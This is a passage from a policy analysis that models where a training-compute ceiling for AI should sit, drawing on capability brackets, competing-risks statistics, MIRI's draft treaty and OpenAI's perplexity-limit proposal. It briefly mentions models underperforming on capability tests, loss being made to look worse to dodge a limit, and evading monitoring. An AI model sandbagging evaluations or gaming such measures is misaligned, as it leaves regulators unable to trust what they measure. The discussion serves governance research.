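For example, with a 30% chance of a route, S is 16% and q × S is 4.8% at 10²³ FLOP, so the route alone accounts for nearly all of the 5%. A 10% chance of a route lowers the 5% quantile by one order of magnitude, while reducing the correlation from 1 to 0 lowers it by only 0.6 orders of magnitude. The median again moves much less, from about 10^26.4 to 10^26.3 FLOP. The numbers are invented, and the route could equally be a small general model taught by a larger one.

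### Combining the brackets

We apply the same formulas to the brackets estimated for the four capability levels, treating each bracket as the 80% interval of a normal distribution. For biology, we mix two such distributions equally, one from the bracket based on Anthropic's precaution and one from the bracket based on the laboratory trial. The distributions for cyber offense and replication each include the 10% chance of a low-compute route. All figures assume the methods of December 2026.

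| Ceiling (FLOP) | Biological weapons | Cyber offense | Replication | Automated research | First crossing, lower limit | First crossing, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.8% | Below 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 10²⁴ | 12% | 1.1% | 5.4% | Below 0.1% | 12% | 17% |
| 10²⁵ | 45% | 5.5% | 17% | 0.3% | 45% | 57% |
| 10²⁶ | 74% | 18% | 33% | 2.5% | 74% | 86% |

If the errors are positively related, as they probably are, the answer lies between the last two columns. Dependence matters even less than in the invented example, because biology contributes most of the risk. The 5% quantile is about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in one column and 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP in the other, less than a factor of two apart.

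These percentages look more precise than they are. The biology figures depend on the assumption that the compute needed has fallen tenfold a year since the tests of 2025. If we instead assume a threefold fall each year when setting the lower ends of both biology brackets, the chance that biology crosses below 10²⁴ FLOP drops from 12% to about 0.5%. The chance of any crossing below that level is then roughly 5 to 7%, mostly from replication, whose bracket is largely guesswork. The result therefore depends far more on the rate of efficiency gains at low compute, which we know little about, than on the correlation.

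The table also suggests where better evidence would help. Automated research may be the most important of the four dangers, but it adds almost nothing to the probability of failure at a ceiling of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, so narrowing its bracket would barely change the estimate at those ceilings. A larger laboratory trial with novices, or a test of replication against real defenses, could change the estimate a great deal.

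### Updating when no crossing has appeared

Suppose we learn that no capability has a crossing point below some amount c₀. The part of the distribution below c₀ disappears, and we scale up the rest so that it adds to 100%:

P(M ≤ c, given M > c₀) = (F_min(c) − F_min(c₀)) / (1 − F_min(c₀))

In the invented example with a correlation of 0.7, F_min is 6.0% at 10²⁵ FLOP and 31.7% at 10²⁶. If we learn that there is no crossing below c₀ = 10²⁵, the chance of one below 10²⁶ falls from 31.7% to (0.317 − 0.060) / 0.940, or about 27%. The 5% quantile rises from 10^24.92 to about 10^25.3 FLOP, only about twice c₀. Learning that a certain amount of compute is safe therefore doesn't justify a ceiling far above it.

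If the capabilities are correlated, learning about one also changes the estimates for the others. If we learn only that cyber offense takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the probability that help with biological weapons takes less than that falls from 2.3% to 1.6%. If the capabilities were independent, it would stay at 2.3%.

In practice nobody learns for certain that M is above c₀. Testers learn only that the models they examined did not reach the levels, which is weaker evidence. Let d be the probability that testers would have found a crossing below c₀ if there was one. By Bayes' rule, the remaining probability of an undetected crossing is

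F_min(c₀) × (1 − d) / (1 − d × F_min(c₀))

If F_min(c₀) is 6.0% and d is 50%, this is 3.1%, so the search has removed only about half of the risk. If testers have examined only large general models, d is close to zero for a specialized route, and the risk from that route hardly changes.

A negative result also weakens with age. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, evidence from December 2026 that nothing crosses below 10²⁵ FLOP will show, a year later, only that nothing crosses below 10²⁴ FLOP. To account for this, we first remove the part of the distribution that the tests have ruled out, then shift the rest, including the cut-off, down by the estimated fall.

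### Why first crossings cannot reveal the correlation

We may not be able to learn from experience how closely the crossing points are related. Medical statisticians have studied a version of this problem, called competing risks. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, considers animals exposed to several possible causes of death. Each cause has a potential survival time, the age at which the animal would die if that were the only cause. The animal dies at the lowest of these ages, and researchers record only that age and the cause. In our case the ages are amounts of compute, and we would record only the amount at the first crossing and which capability it was.

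Tsiatis proved that for any model in which the potential survival times are correlated, we can construct one in which they are independent that predicts exactly the same ages and causes of death. Even an unlimited number of observations can't distinguish the two models.

An example from the paper shows how much the difference can matter. It has two causes of death, and the probability of escaping the first until age t₁ and the second until age t₂ is

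e^(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.1t₁t₂)

If the first cause were the only one, an animal would reach age 5 with probability e^(−0.5), or 61%. A researcher who had perfect data on first deaths but assumed independence would calculate e^(−1.75), or 17%. Both models fit the data perfectly, but they predict very different survival rates if a cure removes the second cause.

Similarly, a ceiling on training compute could rise if governments removed one danger by other means. If strict controls on biological data made it impossible for AI to help with weapons at any realistic amount of compute, how far the ceiling could rise would depend on the other three crossing points. A record of first crossings wouldn't determine the distributions of those three points.

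We can observe at most one first crossing for a given set of methods. If we could observe many, we could estimate the distribution of M directly and set a ceiling against all four dangers without knowing the correlation. Instead, we have to build F_min from separate forecasts and an assumed correlation, and we can't use the one first crossing to check whether that assumption was right.

*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which the theorem no longer applies if researchers also observe variables that influence the survival times. That works for a large population of patients with different characteristics, but not for a single history of AI. It would be more practical to study harmless skills, for which we can observe every crossing and not just the first. Forecasters could predict how much training compute models will need to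 reach set levels in chemistry, programming and long-term planning, then check whether their errors for different skills tend to be in the same direction. The results would apply to dangerous capabilities only by analogy, but they would be the first direct measurements of a correlation that has so far been estimated mostly by judgment.

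## Choosing and revising the ceiling

To turn the distribution of the first crossing into a ceiling, policymakers have to decide how high a probability of failure they will accept. If the tolerated risk is r, the ceiling is the largest amount of compute c for which

F_min(c) ≤ r

The table applies this to the brackets for the four capability levels, with the methods of December 2026. The lower figure in each row holds if errors are independent, and the higher one holds if early crossings overlap as much as possible.

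| Tolerated risk | Ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6 × 10²² to 10²³ |
| 5% | 2.5 × 10²³ to 4 × 10²³ |
| 10% | 5 × 10²³ to 9 × 10²³ |

Accepting a 10% risk instead of 1% raises the ceiling eight- or ninefold. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million, so at the same prices the largest legal run would cost roughly $70,000 or less in the first row and up to $630,000 in the last. A 1% ceiling would forbid runs as large as the one that produced GPT-3 in 2020. The choice between rows is political and can't be settled by calculation, because it depends on how much useful AI people would give up for safety, and on who gains from the models and who would suffer the harm.

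The tolerated risk here is the chance of a crossing, which is higher than the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose a government accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe and thinks that a dangerous capability below the ceiling would cause one 20% of the time. It can then tolerate a 5% chance of a crossing. The tolerated risk must also be set for a specific period. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month. At 1% a month, the risk over a year is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%.

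Some people would reject every row of the table. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which contains MIRI's draft treaty, calls a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and notes that the nuclear industry guards against risks hundreds of times less likely. At 10²² FLOP, the same distributions give a risk of about 0.1%, but that figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the lower tail, and no evidence supports that shape so far out.

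### Existing rules and proposals

| Rule or proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ in general; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer reports its plans, its security for the weights and its safety test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes "systemic risk"; the developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents | In force |
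| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer needs advance approval, and inspectors monitor the run and can pause it | Proposal |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Above 10²⁴, or above 10²³ for post-training | Prohibited | Proposal |

Only MIRI's upper limits are ceilings. The US and EU thresholds select models for attention, and a European developer can avoid the extra duties by showing that its model poses no systemic risk. Heim and Koessler attribute the tenfold difference between the US and EU thresholds to the models each was meant to cover. In mid-2024 the US threshold was higher than the compute of any officially reported model, so it would apply only to future models, while the EU threshold already covered the leading ones. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU figure to 10²⁶, and that neither the US nor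 the EU has an independent way to check the compute that developers report.

New figures from Anthropic make 10²⁶ FLOP look too high even for a filter. On December 4, 2026, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He warned that a 10²⁶ threshold alone could miss capable models. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, adds that the figures include post-training. One reply argues that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still exceed 10²⁶, but that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below it.

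The disclosure also affects the estimate of the first crossing. The extrapolated figure for Opus 4.6, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is at least five times too high if Opus 4.6 is one of the models McCandlish meant. Lowering the estimates for the general routes to cyber offense, replication and automated research by a factor of five reduces the 5% ceiling only to between 1.7 × 10²³ and 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, because most of the early risk comes from biology. But the biology brackets rest on speculative figures for two Claude models from 2025. If those are also five times too high, the 5% ceiling falls to between 6 × 10²² and 8 × 10²² FLOP.

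### What MIRI's limit guards against

MIRI bases its ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP on caution rather than on a probability distribution. It argues that nobody knows where the danger begins and that a ceiling set too high does far more damage than one set too low, so a cautious government should start well below the frontier. It also expects any treaty to take one or two years to come into effect, and better methods to make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable by then.

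A higher ceiling is easier to enforce, since inspectors can find a cluster of 100,000 chips much more easily than one of 1,000. MIRI gives this little weight. It would leave groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored and calculates that such a group would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The lower limit of 10²² FLOP is meant to spare hobbyists and ordinary computer users.

MIRI is mainly worried about superintelligence, AI far better than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive even an AI-assisted biological attack, but not a superintelligence with the wrong goals. MIRI says current models are not yet dangerous in this sense, though it thinks they may be close to some dangerous capabilities. Its ceiling is therefore a bet that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty begins. Inspectors would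 check that monitored runs use only algorithms from a list of those that existed before the treaty began, and the treaty would restrict research into new ones.

The brackets suggest that this ceiling protects much better against automated research than against biological weapons. With current methods, the chance that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could replace a research staff is below 0.1%, but the chance that it could help a novice make a known biological weapon is about 12%. The risk from automated research would also grow while the treaty was being negotiated. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year and the treaty takes effect in two years, a ceiling of 10²⁴ would then carry about the same risk as a ceiling of 10²⁶ does now, which is 2.5% for automated research.

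### One ceiling or several

A general ceiling has to be low enough for the most compute-efficient specialized model, even though most models have nothing to do with that specialty. Separate ceilings can avoid much of this unnecessary restriction. In the invented example with a 30% chance that a specialized biological route exists, a single ceiling with a 5% risk is 10²³ FLOP. If policymakers instead allowed a 2.5% risk from each kind of model, the limit would be about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for general models and about 4 × 10²² FLOP for biological models. The general limit would be about 40 times the single ceiling, and the biological limit a little less than half of it.

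This only works if developers can't move a model from one category to the other. The US order applied its lower threshold to models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Epoch AI identified this wording as a possible gap, citing Galactica, a language model with 120 billion parameters that took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. Galactica's training data included large protein and gene databases but was mostly text, so the lower threshold probably didn't apply to it.

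Suppose 49% of a developer's training data is biological. Under the US order, the developer could have spent almost 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on biological sequences without reaching the general threshold, 490 times the amount that triggered reporting for a biological model. In the example with two ceilings, the same data mix allows about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of biological training. If that training is as effective as it would be in a purely biological model, the total risk rises from 5% to about 21%.

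A developer could also get around the rule by calling its product a chemistry model, or by training a general model first and adding the biological data afterwards, when that data would make up only a small part of the total. MIRI's separate limit on post-training would cover the largest cases of the second method.

A better rule would count the compute used on biological tokens, regardless of what else is in the data or what the developer calls the model. In the example, a model at the general ceiling could then use only 1% of its training compute on biological sequences. But inspectors would have to examine the training data, so the rule would lose one of the main advantages of a compute limit, which is that inspectors can check it without seeing a company's methods.

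Heim and Koessler are unsure whether biology should have its own compute threshold. A threshold makes sense only if more compute reliably means more danger, and few studies have tested this for biological models. They also report that specialized biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so a low threshold would cover many laboratories.

Separate ceilings seem better for a country whose regulators can demand to see training data. A single ceiling is safer for a treaty between rivals who will let inspectors monitor chips but not open files. It restricts harmless research too, but the rivals don't have to trust each other's labels.

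### Exemptions, and dangers below any ceiling

Exemptions can allow some of the useful work that a ceiling would otherwise block. MIRI's treaty allows them for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. But each exemption creates another route to a dangerous capability, and its risk has to fit within the tolerated total. Exempting self-driving systems is unlikely to add much risk on anyone's estimate. A medical exemption is harder to justify, because it would cover many of the models that a ceiling on biological models is meant to stop. Approving individual projects, each with a stated dataset and compute limit, would be safer than exempting a whole field.

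Some dangers may need so little compute that no ceiling could stop them. At the speed MIRI assumes, 16 unmonitored H100 chips would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. If someone could build a dangerous design tool with that much, governments would have to control something else, such as the biological data that Bloomfield and colleagues propose restricting. Those restrictions would also allow a higher ceiling. In the invented example, cutting the chance of a specialized route from 30% to 10% raises the 5% ceiling from 10²³ to about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Controls on data published years ago would achieve much less, since many people already have copies.

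For automated research, governments could control how companies use their models. Lifland and colleagues suggest making a company wait, perhaps nine months, after a model's training ends before using it for AI research. The wait would slow the feedback from each generation of models to the next, even if the models were already capable enough to automate research. Auditors would have to distinguish AI research from the company's other work, which a limit on training runs does not require.

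### When existing models have already crossed

Existing models may already be able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. Anthropic has treated its models as if they can since Opus 4, though it has no proof. A ceiling can't remove a capability that models already have, so policymakers have to decide whether this one should still influence where the ceiling is set.

They could keep the ceiling below the amount of training compute at which such models start to appear. Even if we treat the crossing by Opus 4 as certain, the 5% ceiling is only about 2 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A ceiling this low prevents more developers from training models with the capability, which has some value while the existing ones remain on company servers behind safeguards. But it forbids almost every new general model, and it achieves little once anyone can download a model with the capability. MIRI's treaty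 would let people keep using older models of any size.

Another option is to stop using the ceiling to guard against known weapons and rely instead on safeguards in the models, control of dangerous materials, and preparation for outbreaks. Excluding biology would raise the 5% ceiling only two- or threefold, to about 7 × 10²³ to 9 × 10²³ FLOP, because the low-compute tail of the estimate for autonomous replication would then determine it. Any new open-weight model below the ceiling could help with a known weapon, and without the ceiling as a backstop, the other defenses would have to work every time.

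Policymakers could also move the limit to the next level, novel biological weapons. The bracket for that level starts at 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the level adds almost nothing to the risk at a low ceiling. But the bracket leaves out the possibility that a language-model agent working with a design tool could reach the level with much less compute. If such a route has a 10% chance of existing, with a median of 10²⁴ FLOP and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and all errors are independent, the 5% ceiling falls back to about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP. That cancels the entire gain from dropping known weapons. Moving the limit also means accepting the danger from known weapons and relying on an even less well-supported estimate of the compute needed to reach the next level.

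The best ceiling probably depends on whether the weights are public. While only a few companies hold the capable models, a low ceiling still limits how many people can get such help. After an open-weight release, it seems more sensible to guard the next level and spend much more on the other defenses.

### Is compute too loose a proxy?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute is a poor guide to risk and that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They describe a chain in which compute predicts a model's loss (its average prediction error), loss predicts capability, and capability predicts risk, but each prediction is imperfect. If the correlation at each step were 0.8, and compute and risk were related only through this chain, the correlation between them would be only 0.8³, or about 0.5.

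They reply that a first filter can be crude, and that the alternatives are worse for that step. A company can make its model underperform on capability tests, and risk estimates take a lot of work and rely heavily on expert judgment.

This defends the EU's threshold better than it defends a ban. Heim and Koessler say that crude measures should trigger only light requirements, and that a stricter requirement should normally have a higher threshold. MIRI combines the strictest requirement with the lowest threshold. They disagree about whether it is worse to set the threshold too high or too low. If regulators can correct a mistake later, the threshold should rise with the burden it imposes. If the model might be impossible to contain, a loose proxy is a reason to set the ceiling lower to leave a wider margin.

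Training compute may also be becoming a less reliable proxy for capability. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that laws based on the scale of the main training run are poorly suited to models that improve by reasoning for longer as they answer.

### Limiting perplexity instead

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist offered a different measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare models by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text after pre-training, the first main stage of training. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens

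loss = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. If the logarithm is natural, this is a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each one only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

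Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it falls when better methods let a developer train a stronger model with the same chips. A limit on perplexity therefore doesn't lose its margin the way a limit on compute does. In the rough table of shared errors, using perplexity would remove the uncertainty about reference compute and the rate of efficiency gains, which reduces the standard deviation of the shared error from 0.84 to about 0.54 orders of magnitude.

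The critics mostly object that perplexity misses what happens after pre-training. Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), calls perplexity an excellent research tool but identifies three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports the figures behind the first drawback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A perplexity limit would therefore stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

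Kaplan also thinks a developer could make its loss look worse while barely reducing the model's abilities, and that a limit would lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track, as well as loss, overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring and the speedup of AI research.

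The number is also hard to compare between companies, because it depends on how they split text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict text equally well, with a loss of 0.90 per word. If one uses 1.25 tokens per word and the other 1.5, their losses per token are 0.72 and 0.60, and only the second has gone below a limit of 0.70. Measuring loss per character would fix this, and OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments are easy.

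Deliberate manipulation is harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also worry that unused algorithmic improvements would accumulate under the limit, and that anyone who stole them or broke the agreement could then use them. Another of their concerns is that post-training alone might produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still favor the proposal as one part of a larger set of limits.

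A limit on loss would still require regulators to estimate crossing points. A limit of 0.70 requires a judgment about what a model at 0.69 could do, just as a compute ceiling does. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. Published losses might be more useful as a supplement to the compute ceiling. If developers reported both loss and training compute, regulators could measure how fast efficiency is improving, the number the ceiling depends on most.

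### When to revise

Heim and Koessler expect any compute threshold to need revision in both directions. Better methods are a reason to lower it, while stronger defenses or evidence that the covered models are harmless are reasons to raise it. They recommend a review at least every couple of months. They also mention thresholds that move automatically with the largest existing model. This suits a filter but not a ceiling, because the ceiling would rise just as the largest models became more dangerous.

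If a model trained with less compute than the ceiling reaches one of the capability levels, the ceiling should be lowered immediately. The new ceiling should leave a margin below that model's compute, because the first model to reach a level has usually used more than it needed. The compute estimates for the other capabilities should also fall, to the extent that they share the same errors.

A new specialized route should have the same effect even before anyone completes it, because an unlikely route can still lower the ceiling a great deal. A sign of such a route might be a newly published dataset, an agent that can operate a design tool, or a small model that finishes most of a defended cyber range.

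An expiry date covers the case where nothing visible happens. Take a ceiling of 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP that starts with a 5% risk under independent errors. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the risk is about 14% after six months and 32% after a year. To keep it at or below 5% for a whole term of t years, policymakers have to set

ceiling = (5% quantile at the start) × 10^(−g × t)

where g is the yearly fall in orders of magnitude. With g = 1, a one-year term requires a ceiling of 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, while a six-month term allows 8 × 10²². Restrictions on algorithm research like those in MIRI's treaty would reduce g and make longer terms affordable, if governments could enforce them.

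The law also needs a rule for when negotiators miss the renewal date. If the ceiling lapsed, any country that wanted larger models could get them by blocking the talks. The ceiling could instead fall by a fixed factor at each missed renewal, perhaps threefold every six months. That would roughly match a tenfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a dangerous capability, and it would give every party a reason to resume talks.
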